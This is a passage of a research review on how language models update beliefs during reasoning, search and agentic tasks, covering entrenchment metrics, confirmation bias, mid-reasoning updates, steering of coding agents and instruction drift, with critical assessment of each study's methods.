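| Question 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is zero. Multiplying each change by the signed distance of its starting belief from 0.5 and summing the results gives 0.028. The squared distances sum to 0.20, so $M = 0.028/0.20 = 0.14$. No single row looks suspicious, since reasoning might well make a forecaster surer that an unlikely event won't happen. The problem is visible only in the pattern across questions. If the changes had been +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, the beliefs would have moved further, but $M$ would be zero.

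He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. GPT-4o read each reasoning step and estimated how strongly the model held its view. When models reasoned step by step, $M$ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for the opinions and 0.086 for the papers.

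These scores are for a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up over several steps. With $M = 0.10$ and beliefs centred on 0.5, each step moves a belief 10% further from the centre. A belief of 0.70 would reach about 0.82 after five steps without any new evidence.

A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no special prompt, a difference well within the margin of error. A prompt telling the model to stick to its initial view gave 0.082, though it also produced the only three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning. When two copies of a model debated the question, there was no longer a detectable effect on forecasts, but 11 of 18 debates over papers still showed one.

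For forecasts, a higher $M$ went with lower accuracy, which counts against the idea that a positive $M$ is mostly a habit of style, with the model opening cautiously and committing itself later. He and colleagues scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Setups with an $M$ near zero scored slightly better than 0.25, and those around 0.04 scored worse. No such link appeared for the papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates probably don't explain the positive $M$ either, since an error in the starting belief enters the change in belief with the opposite sign and so pushes $M$ down.

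### Searching for what the model already believes

The Martingale Score experiments tested how models respond to their own reasoning, without outside evidence. A *search agent*, a model that issues its own queries over many steps and reads the results before answering, has far more chances to find evidence that it was wrong. But because it also chooses the queries, an early guess can determine which evidence it sees.

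In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether models revise or defend an early guess, using a classic puzzle from psychology. A hidden rule governs sequences of three numbers, and the model proposes sequences, learns whether each one fits, and guesses the rule. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model's hypothesis is "each number is two more than the last". Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the hypothesis is wrong, whereas 4, 6, 8 fits both rules. Eleven models often proposed sequences that fitted their own hypothesis. Telling them to try to refute it raised the share of rules they found from 42% to 56%.

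*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) looks for the same habit in web research. It uses questions from BrowseComp, a test whose answers usually take long searches to find, and a fixed collection of documents labelled by whether they support the right answer. The researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For more than half of all queries, it first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved material, and this share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models used it only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

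Checking a guess is a sensible way to search, so a query based on one isn't a fault by itself. The second figure is more worrying, although it depends on a narrow definition of using evidence. Evidence counted as used only if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds, so evidence first used later was not counted.

The researchers then removed every supporting document, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. They compared this with having no search, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

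| Model | No search | Search without supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. But the experiment is weak evidence of stubbornness, because an agent that defended its early answers would have kept the correct ones and scored close to 26%. These agents lost most of their correct answers. Misleading documents may have led them to abandon those answers, which would match Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice. Some agents may also have declined to give an answer they couldn't support, which is good behaviour even though it scores zero. The experiment is strong evidence that agents depend on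 finding support for their answers.

Models do worse on search questions when they can't start with a guess from memory. The paper's 335 questions each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, so models answer fewer than 2% from memory. With search, 11 models scored 28% to 43% on these questions, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, though people solved about 30% of both sets. Without a guess to check, the agents also needed more rounds of searching.

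### Decisive evidence and a wrong diagnosis

In web research, it is hard to tell whether an agent had enough evidence to change its mind. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated setting where this can be computed. Each "organism" is a network of 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. One component is faulty, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always on. An agent can run up to 31 experiments, such as blocking a gene or switching on a signal, and see how the traits respond. It must then name the fault before trying to restore healthy traits. All the names are invented, so the agent's training doesn't help.

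Agents were much better at repairing the organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but found the fault in only 55% of them. An agent can often compensate for a fault by adjusting a gene further down the chain.

Because the researchers know each network, they can simulate every possible fault and identify which experiments would distinguish between any two. On the 43 organisms where an experiment could rule out at least one rival explanation, agents ran such an experiment before diagnosing in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. The evidence rarely came too late, since agents typically ran 16 more experiments afterwards. However, agents did little to seek it out, choosing such experiments 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% if they had picked at random.

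The gap between 91% and 30% is slightly weaker evidence against the agents than it looks. A session counts as having met decisive evidence if one experiment separated the true fault from one rival, but many organisms had several rival faults, and some organisms needed a separate experiment for each. The paper's main example has a similar weakness. An agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it three times. Each result fitted the true fault better, but none was clear enough to meet the researchers' own standard for separating the two faults. The agent still blamed G008 after 14 more experiments. It ran an experiment that met the standard only after submitting its diagnosis, when it could no longer change its answer.

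*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of failure in other fields, in an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from chemistry, materials science and electronics. In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered a result at least once and went on without using it. Contrary evidence led the agent to revise a belief in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces using only what the agents wrote, so it may have missed revisions that the agents didn't write down. The figures also can't show why the evidence went unused.

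### Where the reasoning breaks down

Gogleva and colleagues then tested the reasoning in stages. In the first test, a model sees two candidate faults, the reading each predicts for one experiment, and the actual reading, and must say which fault the result supports. For example, a question might state that a trait should be about 0.8 if gene G012 is stuck high and about 0.3 if a certain signal is always on, and that the experiment gave 0.79. Six of the seven models were right on all 69 questions, and DeepSeek V3 was right on 97% of them.

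The second test adds a line telling the model that one of the faults is its current working hypothesis, and asks whether to keep or revise it. When the evidence contradicted the hypothesis, six models revised it in every case and DeepSeek V3 did so in 94%. If anything, the models revised too readily, since each still switched in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases where the two predictions were nearly identical and the result could not distinguish between the faults.

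The remaining tests give the model the complete record of a real investigation, with a median of 22 experiments, and remove one kind of help at a time. When the model is given predictions for every experiment, it only has to find the results that matter. The next step removes the predictions, so the model has to work out what each fault would do. In the last version, it also isn't given the two candidates. The final column shows how often each model found the fault in its own investigation of the same organisms.

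| Model | Candidates and predictions | Candidates only | Record only | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models can find decisive evidence and act on it, but struggle to derive what each explanation predicts. The drop from the first column to the second supports this conclusion, especially since guessing between two candidates would score 50%. The drop also appeared when they repeated the test on records from a different model.

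Two details make the conclusion less certain. Qwen 3.5 named the fault from the record alone 77% of the time but chose correctly between two candidates only 53% of the time, although the second task should be easier. Something about the form of the question must have affected that model's answers. The models also had at most 1,024 tokens per reply, which leaves little room to trace effects through a network of 20 genes, so their apparent inability to derive predictions may be partly due to lack of space.

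The second test is also weak evidence about whether models defend their own hypotheses, because the researchers assigned the hypothesis. Kumaran and colleagues found that models show no special bias toward an answer they treat as coming from elsewhere, so near-perfect revision of an assigned hypothesis would be expected even from a model that rarely revises its own.

The last two columns give a better test. For 42 of the 43 organisms, the record came from one of Claude Opus 4.6's own investigations. When Opus read those records afresh, without its earlier reasoning or preferred hypothesis, it found the fault 58% of the time, the same rate as in its live investigations. With 43 organisms the margin of error is about 14 points, and the short reply limit may have hidden some benefit of a fresh reading. Still, there is no sign that its earlier reasoning held it back. The other models did better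 on these records than in their own investigations, but most of them were also reading about better experiments than their own.

### Document order, dead ends and a user's guess

In *Treating the Symptom*, the agent formed its first suspicion on its own. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) planted the starting point instead. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents. The models searched the documents by keyword and chose which to open.

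Their test of *anchoring*, the tendency to favor whatever comes first, changes only the order of the documents on the first page of results. The page has one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one supporting neither. Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with reliable data. When the researchers placed all the evidence in the prompt, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

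The comparison doesn't establish that searching makes models biased, because the amount of evidence also differs. The first page of results holds one document on each side, while the full set in the paper's worked example has three for the right answer and two for the wrong one. An agent with three tool calls may have only the documents' position to break a tie, but a model with the full set can count how many support each answer. Several agents declined to choose in most trials, which is arguably the best response to an even split.

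Opening the right document kept some models from giving the wrong answer, but not others. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but did in 43% of the other trials. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

Xiao and Yu began the prefix with ten searches along an unproductive path and measured how often the agent switched to a productive one. Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched every time with no history, 87% of the time after ten neutral searches, and 23.5% of the time after ten dead-end searches. In seven other models, the dead-end history lowered the switching rate by only 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the neutral history. Describing the same searches as a previous assistant's work made no detectable difference.

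That last result may not contradict Kumaran and colleagues, who found an effect that depended on whether the answer was the model's own, because a list of searches contains no answer to defend. Agents that continue an unproductive search may simply be imitating the pattern in the prefix, much as models repeat the kinds of errors they find there, and this imitation would not depend on who wrote the prefix.

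In the third experiment, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not fall detectably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The cause differed between models:

- GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the contrary evidence, because they put the suggested name in their queries and the search engine matched it.
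- Qwen3-Next often had the evidence in its results but didn't open it.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it and still lost 15 to 22 points.

Telling models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis had mixed effects on accuracy. Qwen3-Next opened contrary evidence 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by about 30 points with hardly any change in what it opened, so the instruction must have changed how it weighed the documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate.

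### Which insertion would help?

These experiments suggest three reasons why a model might keep a wrong answer, and each one predicts that a different remedy will work.

| Reason | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to an earlier choice | Hiding the answer, attributing it to someone else, or answering afresh from the evidence | Repeating evidence that the model has read |
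| Failure to notice the evidence | Placing the passage at the end of the prefix, or making the agent open sources on both sides | Changing whose answer it is |
| Failure to work out what the evidence implies | Stating what each candidate answer predicts, or giving the model a tool to compute it | A fresh answer from the same raw evidence |

The evidence that models are attached to their early answers is strongest on short questions, where Kumaran and colleagues changed almost nothing except whether the model could see its earlier answer. The evidence is weaker on long tasks. Opus did no better when it worked from its own records without its old reasoning, and relabelling a dead end as somebody else's work didn't help agents abandon it. The Martingale Score shows that beliefs become entrenched during reasoning, but it doesn't distinguish attachment from a bias in how the model judges each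 new argument.

Models clearly fail to notice contrary evidence in search, where an agent may never open the document that refutes its answer. The gene-network tests count against this explanation for results already in the prefix, because most models found the decisive experiment almost every time if they knew what to look for. However, those records were only 1,000 to 1,500 tokens long. The *LiveBrowseComp* agents worked in a context of up to 256,000 tokens, where a passage is much easier to miss.

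For hard problems, the best-supported explanation is that models fail to work out what the evidence implies. This would explain the large gain when the researchers supplied predictions. It would also explain an earlier result from the fact-checking system SAFE, whose checker helped more when its feedback included the next step than when it only identified the error. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, likewise found that agents trained by reinforcement learning were good at gathering evidence but poor at reasoning from it. In such cases, a useful insertion would be something like "If G008 were the fault, blocking it would bring the trait down to 0.3. You measured 0.6." However, someone has to compute the 0.3 first, and in most real investigations no simulator is available to do that.

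Ríos-García and colleagues tried a cruder kind of help, inserting part of a successful run into the prefix before the agent started. One or two good steps improved results on tasks with a known procedure. When tasks required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole run, including most of the reasoning they would otherwise have had to do themselves.

### Answering afresh from the collected evidence

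*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) tested a remedy that should work if the problem is the model's attachment to its earlier answer. An agent searches as usual and keeps two lists, one of what it still needs to know and one of what it has concluded. The software separately stores an exact copy of every sentence the agent reads. When the search ends, the software discards the agent's answer, lists and reasoning, then gives a new call to the same model only the question and the stored sentences.

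In one example, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It had read that Eleanor de Bohun was Humphrey's mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it settled on a wrong candidate. The fresh call answered Mary. A Reflexion agent, which retries a task with notes on its earlier failures, read the same facts in five attempts but named Humphrey's mother every time.

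The new method averaged 66.9 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 58.6 for Reflexion, across three question sets that require linking facts and two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Reflexion scored lower even though it was allowed to stop as soon as an answer matched the answer key. It also used 12.4 model calls per question, compared with 4.9 for the new method.

The comparison closest to this section's question comes from a harder version, in which agents searched 5.2 million Wikipedia introductions. Diehl and Lim scored both the agent's submitted answer and the answer that a fresh call gave from the same collected evidence. The fresh call scored 21.2 points higher with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 points higher with Haiku 4.5.

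Dropping the old reasoning probably explains only part of this gain. The fresh call is given everything the agent has read, whereas during the search the agent has its lists and the latest paragraph. The submitted answers were also unusually poor. GPT-4.1 Mini's would have scored about 40, while an ordinary agent without the lists scored 48 on the same questions. Compared with that ordinary agent, the gain is 13 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 4 for Haiku 4.5. A third version of the final call, with both the stored sentences and the old reasoning, would show how much leaving out the reasoning contributes.

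A fresh answer should work best where the inference is easy once the facts are side by side, as it is with Humphrey's aunt. It did not help Opus on the gene networks, where the facts were already together and the hard part was working out their consequences. It also can't supply a fact that the agent never found. Of the 2,758 answers in Diehl and Lim's main experiment that didn't exactly match the correct one, 1,248 lacked at least one necessary paragraph. Adding the missing paragraphs and calling the model again produced an exact match in 27% of those cases, compared with 1.4% when the model was called again with the same evidence. In the other 1,510 cases, the model had every paragraph it needed. Some of those answers were probably right but worded differently, and the rest were errors that answering afresh did not prevent.

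## Can a reasoning model take in new information while it is thinking?

A reasoning model can take in new information partway through its trace, but it tends to do so less reliably the later the information arrives. Sometimes it dismisses a genuine update as a mistake. Here a user changes the question itself, whereas the search and gene-network experiments kept the question fixed while evidence came in.

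### A problem that changes halfway

Wu and colleagues needed problems whose right answer changes during the reasoning. They took a benchmark problem $p$ with a known answer and had GPT-5 write an altered version $p'$, along with an update $u$ that undoes the alteration:

$$p = p' + u$$

The model starts working on $p'$ and receives $u$ later, so the benchmark's existing answer is the correct one. The researchers checked every problem by hand and accepted over 80% of GPT-5's versions unchanged. The full set has 1,401 problems.

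In one of them, the best readers in each of four school grades take turns in an escape room, and each group uses its full 45 minutes. The last two rows below follow from the others.

| | Altered problem | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Students per grade | 12 | 10 |
| Students in the room at once | 6 | 8 |
| Groups | 8 | 5 |
| Total time | 360 minutes | 225 minutes |

A model that ignores the update answers 360 and gets no credit. This update happens to restate every number the model needs, including the 45 minutes, so the model could solve the problem from the update alone, and a failure here can't be due to missing information.

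The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. Wu and colleagues inserted the update 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the trace. They mainly tested Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's open model Magistral Small 1.2, and repeated the tests on larger and smaller models.

The models were also tested under time pressure. When told to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and lost up to 30% of their accuracy on hard problems. When forced to stop reasoning, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make the answer ten times as long.

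### Doubting the update

Accuracy fell even though the system prompt told the models to expect tagged updates, and it generally fell further when the update came later. The largest loss was about 60%. Wu and colleagues call the most common failure *self-doubt*, in which the model questions whether the update is right and continues with the old version of the problem. They attribute roughly 80% of the errors to self-doubt when the update comes at the 30% mark.

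That share can't hold for every model, because gpt-oss showed very little doubt. It also depends on how GPT-5 interpreted the failed traces, although its judgments matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50.

In the paper's longest example, Qwen3-8B was working on a puzzle about colouring the sides of squares, and the update changed the colours from red and green to red and blue. The model wrote "Maybe the user made a mistake in the update?" and added that the update might belong to a different problem. It then relied on its earlier calculation and answered 82.

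This example illustrates doubt well, but it is a poor example of an error. The paper prints the trace under an unrelated octagon problem whose answer is 371, but the trace describes four unit squares, each with two red sides and two blue. If the squares form a two-by-two grid, 82 is the right count, and renaming a colour doesn't change it.

Doubt may be an ordinary check on unexpected text rather than a fault in itself, and it does harm when the model resolves it in favour of the old premise. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) measured how often reasoning traces expressed doubt before and after experimenters altered them. In unaltered traces, the probability that a sentence expressed doubt was 15.3%. It rose sharply after an insertion, even a harmless one, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Traces that reached the right answer contained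 slightly more doubt than the rest. Wu and colleagues classified only failed traces, so we can't tell from their 80% how often a model doubted an update and then accepted it.

### A sentence in the model's own voice

Wu and colleagues tried a remedy they call *prompt guidance*, which wraps the update in text written as if by the model. The inserted text starts with a sentence saying that an update has arrived. The update is next, then the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user" and a statement that the reasoning now has to change. The insertion ends by introducing the revised reasoning, so the model's next token is part of the revision.

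In one programming problem, a jury scores each band from 0 to $y$, and the update corrects the range to be from 1 to $y$. With guidance, the model worked out that each band now has $y$ possible scores and wrote that this changed its earlier analysis.

Guidance closed the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. It narrowed the gap on AIME and LiveCodeBench, but much of it remained, and Qwen3 was still especially fragile on code.

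The programming updates are more demanding than the mathematical ones. One renames a function in the starter code, shortens a list from four numbers to three, and supplies worked examples and limits on the input values. A model that receives this update at the 90% mark has done nearly all its reasoning without the full specification. But gpt-oss-20b was equally accurate on LiveCodeBench wherever in its reasoning the update came.

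The guidance combines an assurance that the source is reliable with a commitment to revise. Wu and colleagues didn't test these separately. The large effect of a bare "Wait" in Tsui's experiments suggests that the commitment might produce much of the effect without any claim about verification.

That claim is also untrue, because the model has verified nothing, and the same sentence could equally be used to endorse a forged update. Every update in the study was genuine and necessary, so a model that believed anything between the tags would have had an advantage. *ClashEval* avoided the opposite problem by mixing right and wrong documents. Updates should be tested with the same mixture before anyone calls self-doubt a defect, because some of it may be justified suspicion of text that appears in the middle of a model's own reasoning and contradicts the question.

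### The model's turn or the user's

The update can also arrive as a new user message, which ends the model's reasoning and starts a new turn. Wu and colleagues found that this worked slightly worse than a guided update in the model's own turn. The difference was largest for Magistral on GSM8K and MATH-500. Both methods worked better than the bare tagged update.

The user message had no guidance attached, so the fairest comparison is with the bare update, which it outperformed. This fits the earlier finding that models correct an error more readily when it is labeled as someone else's. A user role marker shows the model who is speaking, which is much of what the guidance sentence conveys. The user message was also at a disadvantage because Qwen3 and Magistral often lost the correct format after it. The researchers accepted correct answers in any format, but this doesn't make up for any reasoning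 errors that accompanied the loss of format. A natural next test would be a user message that includes the guidance.

Larger models handle updates better, up to a point. On the easier mathematics, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both handled guided updates well, while Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its accuracy. On AIME, the two larger models also lost accuracy, and Qwen3-32B showed the greatest increase in reasoning length. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model still showed self-doubt but depended less on the guidance than the 20-billion-parameter version.

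### Why late updates do more damage

If the escape-room update arrives 10% of the way through the model's reasoning, the model may have done little more than restate the problem. By 90%, it has worked out 48 students, 8 groups and 360 minutes, and has probably checked them. If the update arrives then, the method is still right, but the model has to replace all three numbers.

The prefix then contains a question and a long trace that agree with each other, and one short passage that contradicts both. Xie and colleagues found that models keep an answer much more often when other text in the prefix supports it. Jia and Mu found that an error early in the reasoning spreads further than a late one, and a wrong number in the question comes before any of the reasoning.

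Harder problems produce longer traces, which could have confounded the effect of update timing. Wu and colleagues therefore grouped the AIME problems by the length of the uninterrupted trace, and within each group later updates were still harder to recover from. However, recovery didn't decline steadily, and updates did more harm in some stretches of a trace than in others.

### Continuing or starting again

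Let $T$ be the length of an uninterrupted trace and $L$ the number of tokens the model writes after an update at fraction $X$. The two options cost, in total,

$$\text{continue} = XT + L, \qquad \text{restart} = XT + T$$

if a fresh trace is about as long as the old one. Continuing is cheaper whenever $L < T$, and in most of the guided tests it was. For gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench, reasoning never exceeded 110% of its original length, even with late updates. If that figure covers the whole trace, as the comparison with restarting implies, an update at the 90% mark costs at most $1.1T$ when the model continues and $1.9T$ when it restarts.

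Continuing saves little computation when an update arrives early. At the 10% mark, a model that still has to write the other 90% saves only $0.1T$. Continuing after a late update saves the most but also carries the greatest risk of a wrong answer, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how well the particular model handles late updates. Wu and colleagues report that gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench and Qwen3 on GSM8K kept around 95% of their full accuracy while using much less computation. On AIME, a developer who cares mainly about accuracy would probably do better to restart.

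Restarting can also take less computation than the token count suggests. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent whose user decides partway through to keep an existing interface. The old plan is now useless, but both plans depend on the same code. A server can stop work on the old plan and reuse the stored computations for the code, so the model doesn't have to read it all again before starting the new plan.

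### When the agent has already acted

Restarting the text doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that were using websites. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip starts from Randyland, an art site in Pittsburgh. One agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong trip. Another changed the starting point and recalculated the routes before answering.

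The test has 165 tasks in three versions. The user adds a missing detail, corrects a mistake, or drops a condition, and by default the message arrives 60% of the way through the run. These are the success rates with the update, and in brackets the rates for agents that never received it:

| Model | Detail added | Mistake corrected | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
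| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |

The agents clearly used the updates. But no run gave the agent the complete request from the start, so the table can't show how much the interruption hurt their performance. Opus might have failed many of these tasks even without being interrupted.

Timing had a different effect here. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when the update came a fifth of the way through and on 55–57% when it came later. Sonnet went from 47% with the earliest update to 42% with the latest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates without an update suggest that this test used added details, which leave most of the earlier work valid. An agent that has already found the right page can make good use of one more detail, whereas Wu and colleagues' updates replaced numbers that the model had already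 used in its reasoning.

Zou and colleagues also tested repeated updates, which the reasoning study did not. Success rose as messages arrived, as expected when each one supplies necessary information. After three mixed updates, Opus had a success rate of 42%, noticeably below its rates with one update, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 39%, about the same as with one. The single-update and repeated-update tests altered the tasks differently, so this is only a hint that splitting a correction over several messages can hurt performance.

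A model can also stop following an earlier interruption after a later one. *EchoChain* (2026), a test of voice assistants that listen while they speak, gives the example of an assistant that starts showing times in two time zones after one interruption and stops after the next. In another example, the assistant acknowledges that the user avoids caffeine and then recommends a drink that contains it.

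### Updates that are late, stale or repeated

Some messages that reach an agent while it is working should not change what it does. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hand parts of a task to *subagents*, separate runs of the same model that report back when they finish. In one task, the agent has negotiated a purchase for $42 and saved the agreement when a slow subagent reports an older offer. The agent should leave the agreement unchanged. In other tasks, the late report is authoritative and the agent has to redo its work.

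All nine agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, completed fewer tasks when reports arrived during the work (26.0% on average) than when they arrived all together at the end (29.7%). The gap is small, but nine results in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. Waiting for every report also means the agent doesn't have to judge which one is current and can't finish before an important one arrives.

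Zeng and colleagues also scored each agent's response to one selected report per task, weighting the agent's actions and the result equally. The agents' overall scores ranged from 19 to 45 out of 100. The average was lowest, at 8.6, for duplicate reports, where the agent mainly had to avoid repeating work. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every report raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. Such a rule helps an agent that ignores new information, but it also makes agents more likely to change work that was fine.

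### How coding agents deliver a message

Commercial coding agents avoid interrupting a model while it is thinking. GitHub's guide for developers building on its Copilot agent distinguishes *steering* from *queueing*. A steering message joins the conversation as a new user message before the next call to the model. If the agent has already committed to using a tool, the message waits until the tool has finished. A queued message waits until the whole turn ends.

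Other products work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, pressing Enter while the agent works adds instructions to the current turn, and pressing Tab queues them for the next one. Kiro, another coding agent, picks up a steering message at the next safe point and combines several waiting messages into one. OpenClaw places the message after the tool results, but the user can also interrupt a running tool. The tool's record then shows that the user stopped it, because otherwise the model might mistake an interrupted tool for a broken one.

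The companies disagree about whether to steer or queue messages by default. GitHub's developer kit queues them, and its guide warns that rapid steering can make the agent's work worse. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes steering as the default. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announces a switch from queueing to steering so that the agent acts on feedback sooner, and advises users who find this too abrupt to begin a message with "When done, then". For a major change of direction, GitHub suggests stopping the turn and starting again, which agrees with the results on hard problems.

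Steering a commercial agent is closer to Wu and colleagues' user-turn test than to their main test, because the message arrives between steps and is labelled as the user's. The losses in their main results therefore may not predict what happens when someone steers such an agent. In the GPT-5.4-Mini test, which stood in for a test of a closed model, the model showed some self-doubt but performed far below its normal level.

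### Training for interruptions

Language models get little training in handling interruptions. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) points out that developers train models on conversations in which each side waits its turn. Wu and colleagues list training for interruptions as future work, and the closest existing methods address slightly different problems.

Some methods let a model take in new information without pausing its reasoning. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model handles token positions so that it can read new input, reason and write its reply at the same time, without extra training. The reply begins within about 5 seconds, whereas the ordinary method could take minutes. The model still needs a way to deal with new input that contradicts its reasoning.

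*Plantain* (2025) trains models to alternate between hidden reasoning and short messages to the user, including an early statement of the plan. If the user rejects the plan, the model adjusts it, and the reasoning that follows is short because little has to be redone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking can also show its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it during the response. Both methods let the user correct a mistake early, before much of the reasoning depends on it, but neither makes a model better at absorbing a late correction.

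## Do reminders keep a model to its instructions?

Reminders usually move a model's behaviour back towards its instructions, but seldom all the way. They address *instruction drift*, in which a model stops following an instruction that is still in its prefix. For example, a coding agent told to run the tests after every edit may do so for the first few edits and then stop. Unlike an update from the user, a reminder doesn't change the task.

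### Knowing a rule without applying it

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tests whether models that drift from an instruction have lost it or only stopped applying it. The user sets a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks questions that invite other kinds of answer. Whenever a model broke the rule, the researchers used a copy of the conversation to ask the model what the rule was.

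Seven models failed 79 of 875 tests, and in 70 of those failures the model could still state the rule. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other six models could also still state the rule in 27 of their 32. Some of the failures may not be drift, because an answer that followed the rule also failed if it didn't properly answer the question.

### Steady decay or a stable level

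One explanation for drift is that the instruction loses influence as the prefix grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction would receive 10% of it in a prefix of 500 tokens and 0.1% in one of 50,000. Real attention is far from even, but if this explanation is right, the model should follow the instruction less and less closely as the conversation continues.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue instead that drift settles at a stable level. They measure it by comparing a model's next-token probabilities $q_t$ at turn $t$ with those of a reference model, $p_t$:

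$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The reference is GPT-4.1 with the original goal in its prefix, and $D_t$ is zero if the two models agree exactly. The divergence then changes from turn to turn according to

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g_t$ is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, the model hovers around some level $D^*$. To find that level, Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, and solve for the point where the change is zero, $D^* = -a/b$.

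In the synthetic task, a model rewrites a passage in three formal bullet points while the user increasingly asks for anecdotes and a chattier style. For Llama-3.1-8B, $a$ is 29.2 and $b$ is −1.43, so $D^*$ is 20.4. The line predicts that a divergence of 25 will fall by 6.6 and a divergence of 15 will rise by 7.7.

A negative slope is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. If $D_t$ were pure noise around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the slope would be about −1. The slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B are −0.96 and −1.05. Each conversation also has only eight turns, so there are only seven changes to fit.

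The effect of reminders on $D^*$ is no clearer. With reminders at turns 3 and 6, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. The 8B model's slope with reminders was −2.44, so each deviation from 17.6 would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, and the process would never settle.

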